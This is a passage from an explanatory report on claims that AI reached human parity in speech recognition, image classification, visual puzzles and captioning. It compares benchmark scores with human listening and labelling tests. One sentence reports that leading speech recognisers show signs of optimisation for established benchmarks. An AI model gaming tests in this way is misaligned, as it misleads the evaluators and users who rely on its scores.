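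The faulty references also exaggerate the slowdown in progress. Before 2016, the record error rate on Switchboard had been halving about every 2.8 years. It fell from 5.8% in 2016 to 4.3% in 2021, a halving time of more than 11 years. If the references and scoring rules added the same 2.3 points to both scores, the genuine errors fell from 3.5% to 2.0%, a halving time of about six years. Progress on this test therefore slowed even without the added errors.

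### Whisper and training on web audio

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system was trained on 680,000 hours of speech. That is 340 times as much as Microsoft had used in 2016. Paid workers had transcribed most of the earlier training data, whereas OpenAI collected audio from the web that already had transcripts. This is called weak supervision, because nobody checks the transcripts one by one and many contain mistakes. But the recordings cover far more voices, microphones and background noises than telephone calls between volunteers do.

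Whisper has an encoder, which turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one piece of a word at a time. At each step the decoder uses both the sound and the words it has already written, which helps when a word is hard to hear. It therefore works like a language model that also takes sound as input.

It also lets Whisper write fluent text that nobody spoke. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found that Whisper models left out fewer words than other recognisers but inserted more when the noise was loud. Sometimes the decoder kept repeating the same words. On the worst clip, it wrote so many extra words that the error rate exceeded 2,000%.

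Later developers connected a speech encoder to a complete language model already trained on written text. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, from July 2025, combines NVIDIA's own speech encoder with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Such a recogniser starts with broad knowledge of names, phrases and subjects that it would otherwise have to learn from transcripts.

Developers now compare these systems on the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, a public ranking that combines many test sets, including audiobooks, meetings and company earnings calls. Metzger and colleagues describe Canary as the leading multilingual model, with an average error rate of about 5%. Error rates are much lower on easier material. NVIDIA's Parakeet, trained on about 120,000 hours of English, has an error rate of 1.7% on the clearer LibriSpeech audiobooks, compared with 5.8% for Baidu's paid transcribers in 2015.

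Two recognisers with the same average error rate of 5% can perform very differently. One might have an error rate of 5% on each of eight test sets, while the other has 3% on seven sets and 19% on the eighth. The second would be better for most users but nearly useless for anyone whose speech resembles the eighth set. The average also leaves out any group of speakers that no test set includes.

Developers also know which test sets count. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading recognisers already show signs of optimisation for the established benchmarks. The team works at Hume AI, which sells voice technology. The team's benchmark scores accents, emotional speech, background noise and conversation separately, and each exposed failures that tests on clean speech had missed.

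### Listening tests in noise

Leaderboards have no human baseline, so only listening tests can show parity. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested native British English listeners against Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0. They mixed sentences with either pub noise or a steady hiss in the same pitch range as speech, at several volumes. Some speakers wore cotton face masks. The sentences came without context, and each word was hard to predict from the ones before it.

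The listeners did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the small version of Whisper. The largest Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. Pub noise is the more natural test because it contains other voices and keeps changing.

The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that Whisper, the model that outperformed the human listeners, was trained on more than 500 years of speech, while wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 40 days. People learn to recognize speech within a few years of childhood.

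Human and machine mistakes no longer looked alike. When listeners missed something, they tended to write down a fragment of the sentence. Wav2vec 2.0 produced gibberish in the hardest conditions, and Whisper produced a grammatical phrase that was completely wrong. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise*, a study of English by non-native speakers, also found that Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners, and that its answers differed more from theirs as the noise grew louder. Anyone who uses a transcript without checking it is more likely to be misled by an invented phrase than by a fragment, which is visibly incomplete.

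In 2026 de Oliveira and colleagues published a test with 20 listeners and 30 English recordings of about 11 seconds each. They added background noise, in some cases slightly louder than the speech, and then ran the noisy recordings through five noise-removal programs. The listeners could replay every clip. The table shows error rates calculated from the reported accuracies and includes the noise-removal programs that gave listeners the best and worst results.

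| Listener or recogniser | Clean speech | With noise | After the best noise removal | After the worst noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 28.8% | 40.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 3.9% | 29.8% | 18.9% | 31.5% |
| Whisper, small multilingual version | 2.6% | 14.6% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 22.1% |
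| Parakeet | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 26.6% |

In noise, the listeners made almost three times as many errors as Parakeet. In 2015, by contrast, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 made nearly twice as many errors in real noise as its paid transcribers. The recordings differ, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable, but the change is too large for that difference alone to explain. All the systems in the table except QuartzNet beat people on clean speech, so performance in noise separates the recognisers trained on huge amounts of varied audio from the rest.

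Removing the noise made both people and the best recognisers worse at recognising speech. Noise-removal programs leave faint distortions that people and recognisers have rarely encountered. Removing the noise did help wav2vec 2.0 and QuartzNet, which coped badly with it.

The human scores may be somewhat low. De Oliveira and colleagues describe their participants only as people from diverse backgrounds, and some may have been listening to a foreign language, which could have lowered their scores a good deal in noise. Even in quiet, native listeners in one of the studies Lippmann collected got 2.6% of the words in newspaper sentences wrong, while Dutch listeners got 7.4% wrong.

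Machines still do worse than people in some tests. *Effect of simulated hearing loss on automatic speech recognition*, a 2024 study, tested four recognisers on noisy recordings with echoes, processed to simulate hearing loss. Listeners with hearing loss had an error rate of 36.1%, compared with 57.7% for the best recogniser. These were unusual conditions, since the listeners had lived with their hearing loss and the recognisers had never trained on the simulated kind.

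### Children, older people and speech disorders

Speech recognisers learn mostly from the speech of working-age adults. *Back to Basics* (2026) found that they were much less accurate, though to varying degrees, on children, older adults and people with accents. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which used ten hours of test speech for each age group in English and in Chinese, also found a gap for children and older adults. Neither result shows whether recognisers match human accuracy, because people may also find these speakers harder to understand.

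In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) in Delft compared native listeners with leading recognisers on Dutch speech from children, older adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of Belgium. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners and in some cases better. The best recogniser was Google Telephony, a commercial system for phone calls. The team calls the results preliminary and says they depend on which recordings go into the test.

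*Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, a bachelor's thesis by Huisman (2026), describes the part on children in more detail. Twenty adults transcribed 40 sentences that children aged 7 to 11 had spoken to a machine. The error rate was 17.6% for the adults, 12.8% for Google Telephony, and 18.5% for a university system. None of the differences was statistically significant. Parents did no better than people without children.

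The adults heard each sentence only once, as they would in conversation. In an earlier small trial, one person had an error rate of 20.4% after one hearing and 13.7% on a second attempt with up to three hearings. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, but the improvement is larger than Google's lead over the average listener. A professional transcriber who can rewind might therefore match Google. The children were also fairly old, and the thesis excluded clips that were hard to hear, so the result provides little evidence about a three-year-old in a noisy kitchen.

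Speech affected by dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the muscles used for speaking, is much harder for both people and machines to recognise. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) studied one speaker with severe dysarthria. Listeners and three standard recognisers, including Whisper, all had average error rates above 70%. After extra training on recordings of this speaker, the recognisers made fewer errors than the listeners but still got more than 23% of the words wrong.

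The listeners had no such training, so the result shows that a recogniser can learn a particular voice, as friends and carers do. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), a Czech study, suggests that such people can still do better than a recogniser. It describes a speaker whom eight strangers could not understand at all from sound alone. A recogniser trained on this speaker did much better than the strangers. But the best human listener, an assistant used to understanding the speaker by ear, made significantly fewer errors than the recogniser, though the assistant's character error rate was still 42%.

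### Accents from one release to the next

Metzger and colleagues tested whether differences in error rate between accents shrink as recognisers improve. They compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, from Mozilla's version of Deep Speech to Meta's Omnilingual, on recordings that none of the developers had used for evaluation. They divided the recordings into eight test sets. For each set and system, they subtracted the error rate on a standard American or southern British accent from the rate on the accent that was hardest overall.

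The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream American English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In the set of British and Irish recordings, it grew again with the latest releases, and Omnilingual's gap was back at the average for the whole period. In the other set, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points.

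New systems could also be much worse than old ones. Meta's MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than the preceding system on short sentences by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. When Metzger and colleagues averaged all the cases in which a later system did worse than an earlier one, the loss was 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 points for mainstream American speakers. Despite its place on the leaderboard, Canary had an error rate 6.7 to 10.1 points higher than older versions of Whisper on some Cantonese and Nkore accents.

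The likely reason is that developers notice a loss only if they test for it. Of 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports, 12 addressed a range of accents in any way, while all 61 included mainstream American English.

The study tracks prominent systems as they were released, and some of them, like MMS, were designed to cover many languages and were less accurate in English as a result. A user free to choose the best system for a given accent would see steadier progress. But most people use whichever recogniser their phone, bank or doctor has installed, and an update can make it less accurate for them.

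These gaps are consistent with the listening tests, because the accent study did not test human listeners. In Baidu's 2015 test, the mostly American transcribers did about as badly as the machine on Indian accents, but matching them is of little use to speakers whose neighbours understand every word.

### People talking at once

The telephone benchmarks recorded each side of a call separately, so they mostly avoided having several speakers on the same recording, one of the most common difficulties in real conversation. Microsoft's 2016 system assumed one speaker per side and did badly when two people shared one end of the line. Its error rates were 37.5% and 64.7% for the two people who spoke less than the person sharing their line, compared with 11.0% for CallHome as a whole.

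Overlapping speech is still a weak point for speech recognisers in 2026. Ayllon and colleagues include it in their conversational tests, along with background talkers, and list both among the conditions that expose failures. They compare the recognisers with reference transcripts, not with human listeners, so the size of any human lead is unknown. Patman and Chodroff's test in pub noise is the closest comparison with listeners, and it was the only condition in which Whisper did not outperform them.

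The best recognisers of 2026 have therefore reached parity with ordinary listeners on fluent English from one speaker at a time, in quiet and in most kinds of noise. They have probably also matched routine commercial transcription of telephone calls. The Dutch results suggest parity for older children too, though on few recordings. The recognisers do not match listeners who know a severely impaired speaker well. For many accents, nobody has yet compared them with listeners from the same place as the speaker, who would set the hardest standard. Nor has anyone compared them with people in the same room, who would set the hardest standard for overlapping speech.

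## Image recognition after the human score was passed

The human score on ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one man, Andrej Karpathy. When Google's GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.7%, nobody knew how well a person would do. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes the web page he built to find out. It showed a photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and the labeller clicked on five categories.

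Karpathy found the task much harder than he had expected. He had thought of paying crowd workers, then students, and ended up recruiting people from his own laboratory, who had error rates of 13% to 15%. They did no better when he used GoogLeNet's guesses to cut the list to about 100 categories, because they kept overlooking the right one. So he did the work himself. He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the contest's test set, at about one a minute, though a dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes. GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500 photographs. The difference between its error rate and Karpathy's is statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.022).

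A second volunteer practised on 100 photographs, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute almost half of the volunteer's errors to categories the volunteer had not thought of. Whether machines had caught up therefore depended on which trained person they were compared with. The two volunteers also made different mistakes. Of the 204 photographs that both labelled, they both got only five (2.4%) wrong, while GoogLeNet's error was 4.9%.

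Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different mistakes. The table shows the number of errors by cause, out of about 76 for Karpathy and 102 for GoogLeNet. Some rarer causes are omitted.

| Cause of the error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Did not think of the category | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | – |
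| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Colour or contrast filter on the photograph | at most 1 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy or statue of the object | 0 | 6 |

Most of Karpathy's errors came from gaps in knowledge, which more study would have reduced. GoogLeNet missed things that anyone can see, such as sunglasses on a standing person. Both failed on 30 photographs. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about five, so some photographs were hard for both. About five of the 1,500 photographs had wrong labels.

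### How 4.94% became "superhuman"

In February 2015, five months after Karpathy's post, a Microsoft team reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (2015). The same team won that year's contest with the residual network ten months later.

The February system averaged six networks of up to 22 layers and introduced two improvements. The first was a new rule for choosing the initial random weights. Under the usual rule, the signal shrank by a factor of about 1.4 per layer, or roughly 33,000 over 30 layers, and a 30-layer network learned nothing. The team set the variance of the weights to 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, which keeps the signal at about the same strength in every layer. The second improvement was a unit that multiplies negative inputs by a slope learned in training, instead of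 setting them to zero as the standard unit does.

The lead over Karpathy was 0.16 percentage points, or two to three photographs in 1,500. Chance alone could have put his error rate between about 4% and 6%, so the February result was a statistical tie. The residual network's error rate of 3.57%, at the end of the year, was clearly lower than his.

The team wrote that its result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Its system misclassified 49% of the images of letter openers and 36% of those of restaurants. In an update to his post that month, Karpathy added that human accuracy "is not a point" but depends on effort. His own error rate was 5.1% and his lab mates' was 15%, and he thought a group of dedicated experts might reach 3%.

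Later accounts left out these qualifications. The AI Index and the newspapers that drew on it reported that machines had surpassed people. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as what "a trained human achieves", uses the word "super-human", and names the residual network as the first to reach that level.

### New photographs of the same kind

A network that has learned to recognise the 1,000 categories should do equally well on new photographs of them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a second test set of 10,000 pictures. They took photographs from the same website as the original set, Flickr, uploaded in about the same years, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions.

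Every network did worse on it. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most of them, and the best network's top-5 error rose from 4% to 10%, which put it back at about the level of the 2013 and 2014 winners. Researchers had been tuning their networks on the old photographs for years, so the obvious suspicion was that the networks had adapted to that particular set. In that case the newest networks should have lost most. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed:

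new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the scores were almost identical to the old ones.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to how the team had matched the difficulty of the two sets. The match relied on the share of crowd workers who agreed that a picture showed its category. With few workers per picture, some poor pictures get a high share by chance, and selecting on the share lets some of them into the set. Correcting for this left 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

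Taken alone, these two papers cast more doubt on the test than on the claim of human parity. They show that a difference of a few points on ImageNet can depend on how someone sorted the pictures. No humans took the new test, so human scores might have fallen just as much as the models' did.

### Five people and a labelling guide of 400 pages

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, supplied the missing human scores. They also replaced top-5 error with a measure that allows one guess and accepts any correct answer. Top-5 error allows five guesses, and ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a system that recognizes a turtle can name all five and be marked correct without telling them apart. Top-1 error is too strict for pictures that show several objects. To establish which answers were correct, three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 different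 answers that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 pictures.

Five of the paper's authors then took the test. They trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge. Each labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs, which took a median of 36 hours. The table compares their error rates with those of a standard residual network and the best network in the study, which had also trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

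| | Old photographs | New photographs | Old, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.8% | 24.3% | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Best network | 4.5% | 10.4% | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| Person A | 8.1% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Person B | 5.3% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Person C | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Person D | 4.3% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Person E | 2.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

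Each of the five people's accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the two sets, while the best network's error more than doubled. So even if the new photographs are harder for some technical reason, that difficulty barely affected the people's accuracy.

This weakens the parity claim. By the new measure, the networks of early 2015, when the word "superhuman" first appeared, were 3 to 9 points behind these five people. The best network of 2020 matched the average of the five on the old photographs but trailed the best of them, and on the new photographs it trailed all five. On the 590 categories of objects, it trailed all five on both sets. The people lost their points on animals. All five got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Of the 27 photographs that all 72 networks got wrong, 19 showed objects such as a cup or a nail.

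Persons A, B and C had helped to check the answers and had seen the test pictures before, though they then avoided them for six months. This probably matters little, because D and E had never seen the pictures and E did best on the old set. It matters more that hardly anyone prepares as these five people did. The machines had outscored people with an afternoon's practice, such as Karpathy's lab mates, long before this test.

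### Wrong labels and the mistakes that remain

Four groups examined the labels between 2020 and 2022. Shankar's group found that 18% of the old pictures had more than one correct label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had crowd workers judge up to eight possible labels at a time for each of 24,889 disputed pictures. When a recent network disagreed with the original label and only one was right, the network was usually right, so in this limited sense the networks had overtaken the people who made the test.

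Beyer and colleagues also found that part of the recent progress did not reflect better recognition. A picture of a desktop computer nearly always shows a monitor and a keyboard too, and all three are ImageNet categories. A system that recognised everything and picked one correct answer at random would match the official label for these pictures 30% of the time. The best networks matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned which object the labellers tended to choose. A one-point gain on the official labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the corrected labels among older networks, but only 0.51 points among newer ones.

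Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. Five crowd workers reviewed each one. For 2,916 pictures (5.8% of the set), fewer than three workers agreed with the label. A majority preferred a different label for 1,428 of these, and for the rest the workers saw both objects, saw neither, or could not agree. The 5.8% rate is far above the 0.3% Karpathy had noticed, partly because it includes these unclear cases. Networks could still reach a top-5 error of 2% because five guesses usually leave room for both the correct label and the dataset's wrong one.

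The same check found 15 doubtful labels among the 10,000 test digits of MNIST. The record program misread only 21 of the 10,000 digits, so a program that beats it may do so largely by matching the labellers' mistakes.

Label errors make the test less reliable but have little effect on the parity claim, since a wrong label lowers a person's score and a machine's score equally. The machine has a small advantage, however, because it can learn the labellers' habits from 1.2 million training pictures.

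By 2022 the best networks made so few mistakes that people could examine every one. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a network with three billion weights on the roughly 20,000 old pictures whose answers Shankar's group had checked. It made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five researchers decided that 298 of them were correct or at least debatable, which lowered the network's error rate from 3.7% to 2.1%. For example, the network had answered "taxi" for a plain yellow car. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and confirmed the answer.

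That is about as good as the trained people of 2020, at least on old photographs. But the panel called 41% of the 378 genuine mistakes "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who knew the categories. For example, the network mistook a tray of dough pieces for a jigsaw puzzle. Major mistakes affected fewer than one picture in a hundred. Machines had probably reached parity on ImageNet by then, seven years after the headline, but they still made some mistakes that no person would.

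### Odd angles, noise and deliberate deception

ImageNet consists of photographs that people chose to put online, which usually show the object from its best side. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked crowd workers to photograph things in their own homes, turned at odd angles and in unlikely rooms, such as a chair lying on its back in a bathroom. Networks trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on these pictures. Beyer and colleagues describe this as a strong shift from the kind of picture the networks had learned from. The drop does not refute parity on ImageNet, but it counts against the wider claim that machines recognise objects as well as people do, because a person has no trouble recognising a chair on its back.

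In the 2018 study *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues had people and neural networks sort photographs into 16 broad categories after adding noise, reducing the contrast or blurring the image. The networks' accuracy fell much faster than people's as the distortions grew stronger. Training a network on one distortion made it better than people at that distortion but hardly helped with the others. This was good evidence that networks had not reached human parity beyond clean photographs.

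That result no longer held in 2021, when the group repeated the comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. It tested newer networks, some trained on far larger collections, and the best of them matched or beat people on most of the distortions. Speech recognition in noise improved similarly, and for much the same reason. The networks still made different mistakes from people, however. Vasudevan and colleagues cite a finding by Geirhos's group that networks make remarkably similar mistakes to one another, but that these overlap with people's mistakes only slightly more than they would by chance.

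Adversarial examples are pictures altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to see, to make a network give a wrong answer. A network might label an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Such pictures do not affect scores on ordinary photographs, so they are weak evidence about parity as this report defines it. They matter where someone has a reason to deceive the system, as with a camera that checks identities. Shankar and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and others in which altered pictures also misled people who had only a short time to look.

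### Counting, tracing and comparing in 2026

Today's leading systems are multimodal language models, which answer questions about a picture in words rather than choosing from a list of 1,000 labels. The model converts the picture into a sequence of numerical codes and processes them together with a written question. It can explain a chart or solve a geometry problem from a photograph. Researchers have therefore moved from testing whether models can name objects, such as dogs, to looking for tasks that are easy for people but hard for the models. *BabyVision* (2026) takes this approach, with 388 questions on visual skills that people acquire before they can talk.

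The largest gap between people and models appears in *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026). The test has 17 kinds of task, such as counting the separate fields in an aerial view, following a rope through its tangles, or finding the differences between two panels. A program draws each puzzle, so the answer is known exactly, and an image generator turns the drawing into something like a photograph. Three people got 96.1% of the 85 puzzles right and needed 34 seconds for each. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which led many rankings of reasoning and programming at the time, got 3.5%.

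On counting tasks, the models counted too few objects, and the shortfall grew with the number of objects. On three tasks that required listing the stops along a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never completed a path. When comparing two panels, they tended to answer that nothing had changed. Longer reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% at its lowest setting and 10.6% at its highest, which cost almost a hundred times as much per puzzle.

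Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that people keep looking back at the picture. A person following a rope moves their eyes along it and returns when they lose their place. A model receives the picture once, as a fixed set of codes, and any description it writes captures a tangle of rope poorly. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since a model could in principle go back to the codes as it reasons.

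Models can make up for some of this by writing programs that analyse the picture. With such tools, Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the puzzles, and each puzzle took 14 minutes and cost $7.63. It did well on puzzles where a program can cut out a shape and measure it. It solved 10 of 25 path-following puzzles. None of the three systems tested with tools solved any puzzles that involved counting tangled loops, on which the people made no mistakes. The programs often misread shadows and textures, and the models did not detect these errors. In one maze, a program mistook a shaded hedge for a corridor, and the model accepted a route that ran through it.

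GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 have since had successors. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published on 13 November, tests models including GPT-6 Astra on 2,876 questions about pictures. It includes only questions that three people had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2%. Models had three tries at each question and needed only one correct answer, so their scores would be lower with a single try.

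| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Recognising contours | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Judging directions and changes of viewpoint | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Reading text exactly as written | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

Models can misread text by correcting its spelling. A speech bubble in a comic contained the misspelt word "cirto", and four leading models, given three tries each, all read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout". Whisper makes a similar error with noisy speech when it produces a fluent phrase that nobody said.

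People score 100% in this comparison because the researchers removed every question that someone got wrong, along with questions that the models found easy. The 34-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and people therefore overstates the gap in everyday use. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests the ability to tell what a whole picture shows when its parts give only hints, did not exclude questions that people got wrong. On the same 60 items, two people scored 67%, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus 30% and GPT-5.5 18%. In one of its 12 groups of tasks, the best model scored 88%, above the human average of 71%.

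ImageNet was biased the other way, in favour of machines. Its categories include 118 breeds of dog, which suits a machine that has memorised a million labelled pictures, and it doesn't test counting. A fair overall comparison would need pictures and questions in the proportions people encounter them, and none of these tests was designed to provide that.

Models close gaps quickly once a test exists. Zhang and colleagues report that several 2024 tests, which other groups had designed to separate seeing from guessing, were largely saturated by mid-2026. On *HumanSightBench*, OpenAI's score for tracing lines tripled from one model generation to the next. Part of that jump may be an artefact. Every model's tracing score is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 questions, and if the researchers used older models to weed out easy questions, those models' scores are too low. But almost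 every ability improved, so most of the improvement is probably real. Counting is still the weakest ability. Shown a picture with 106 rings of one colour, GPT-6 Astra counted 56, then 78, then 121.

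## Captions and translation: writing that can be checked against a source

Captions and translations are easier to grade than other writing because a reader can compare a caption with the photograph and a translation with the original text. Developers claimed human parity in captioning and translation years before anyone made a serious case for it in essays or stories. In both fields, whether systems appeared to match humans depended on the judge.

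The first judges were mostly programs. The best-known automatic score, BLEU, came from researchers at IBM in 2002. A program takes every word of the machine's text, and every sequence of two, three and four words, and checks which of them also occur in a reference that a person has written. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares that match, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. A small example needs only single words and pairs, so that the score is the square root of p₁ × p₂. Suppose the reference translation is "the minister did not resign on Monday".

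| Translation | Words matched | Pairs matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The minister did indeed resign on Monday" | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 |
| "The minister stayed in office on Monday" | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0.44 |

The first translation has the opposite meaning but scores much higher. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, and BLEU was quick to compute and accurate enough for developers to check whether their system had improved since last month.

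BLEU is much less suitable for comparing machines with people. To calculate a "human BLEU", researchers score one person's text against other people's, as they would a machine's. The result measures how similar people's wording is. If five people each mention a different detail of a photograph, all five captions can be excellent and the human BLEU will still be low. A network trained to predict the likeliest words produces something close to the average caption, which overlaps with everybody's. The Chinese-to-English scores that Shakirov cited in 2016 have this weakness.

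### How a network captions a photograph

The captioning systems of the mid-2010s joined the two kinds of network that had done best on images and on text. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, describe the one they built at Google. Its first half, the encoder, is a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The team removed the last step, in which the network picks a label, and kept the list of numbers just before it as a summary of the picture. The second half, the decoder, is an LSTM that receives this summary once and then writes the caption word by word. Training raises the probability of the captions that people wrote for each picture:

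log P(caption given picture) = log P(word 1 given picture) + log P(word 2 given picture and word 1) + …

The sum continues up to a special stop word, which the network uses to end the sentence. The design came from translation, where the encoder reads a sentence in one language and the decoder writes it in another.

To find a probable caption, the program keeps a shortlist of partial sentences, extends each by one word and retains only the best. With a shortlist of 20, 80% of the network's captions matched a sentence in the training data word for word. A shortlist of three reduced this to 60% and worked best, although Vinyals and colleagues had expected a longer one to help because it finds more probable captions. They concluded that either the network had memorised too much or the most probable caption was not the one people liked most.

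### First by BLEU, far behind by eye

In spring 2015 the organisers of COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, held a captioning competition. Teams could train on 82,783 photographs with five human captions each. Google's system tied for first place with one from Microsoft Research. The table compares Google's captions with human ones, first by three automatic scores and then by human judges' opinions.

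| Measure | Google's system | People |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| CIDEr (shared phrases, with more weight on rare ones) | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| METEOR (also accepts synonyms) | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| Judged as good as a human caption or better | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Passed for a human caption | 31.7% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.84 |
| Detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 3.43 |

When the organisers used 40 reference captions per picture, human captions ranked 13th of 16 by BLEU, sixth by CIDEr and third by METEOR, but human judges ranked them first on every question. The 63.8% in the table comes from comparing human captions with other human captions, so parity on that question would be about 64%. The best machine scored less than half that.

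An earlier test by Vinyals and colleagues had the same outcome. On a smaller set of photographs, their network scored 63 on single-word BLEU and people scored 70. The gap looked wider when crowd workers rated the captions from 1 to 4, giving the network's captions an average of 2.37 and the human captions 3.89.

About half a year before the challenge, Howard had predicted that machines would pass people at writing captions within roughly a year. The best share in the challenge was still only 27%, little more than the quarter he had cited, even though the organisers counted ties in the machine's favour. The two tests differ too much to measure the change exactly, but they show no sign of the leap he expected. The automatic score alone would have seemed to support his prediction, because it had risen quickly. Google's team estimated that its changes since the first version had added 8 BLEU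 points.

### Unfamiliar objects and longer descriptions

Microsoft made the next widely reported claim in October 2020, when it announced that its system could describe pictures as well as people do. Xiaowei Hu, Xi Yin and colleagues describe the system in *VIVO*. They tested it on nocaps, a set of photographs chosen to include hundreds of kinds of object missing from COCO's captions, so copying a training caption would not help. The system first learned what objects such as accordions look like from pictures with one-word tags, then learned to write captions from COCO's full sentences.

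This was a real advance on the 2015 system. But the claim of parity rested on CIDEr, where the system scored 86.6 and people scored 85.3. Machines had already beaten people on that measure five years earlier, even though human judges rated the machines' captions much worse. People still scored higher than Microsoft's system on SPICE, an automatic score that compares the objects and relations named in two captions.

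*CapArena*, a 2025 paper by Kanzhi Cheng, Wenpo Song and colleagues, provides better evidence. They collected more than 6,000 votes from people choosing the better of two detailed descriptions of a photograph, some of which were written by humans. Leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o matched or beat the human writers, though most models with openly available weights did not. Several automatic scores again ranked the models differently from the voters.

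So machines did reach parity on captions, according to human judges, about nine years after Howard's date. The task had also changed from writing one sentence to writing a full paragraph, which probably suits a model that can list many details. The writer of a description also chooses what to mention, so a model that cannot count the rings in a picture can write "a heap of coloured rings" without losing votes.

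### What shape is a Frisbee?

One of the captions from Google's 2015 system was "A man throwing a frisbee in a park". Two years later, Brooks used almost the same example in MIT Technology Review to argue that people misjudge such systems. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old baby can play. According to Brooks, image-labelling systems had "no chance of answering those questions". He said that people confuse performance with competence when they see a machine perform one task and assume it can do everything that a person who performed that task could do.

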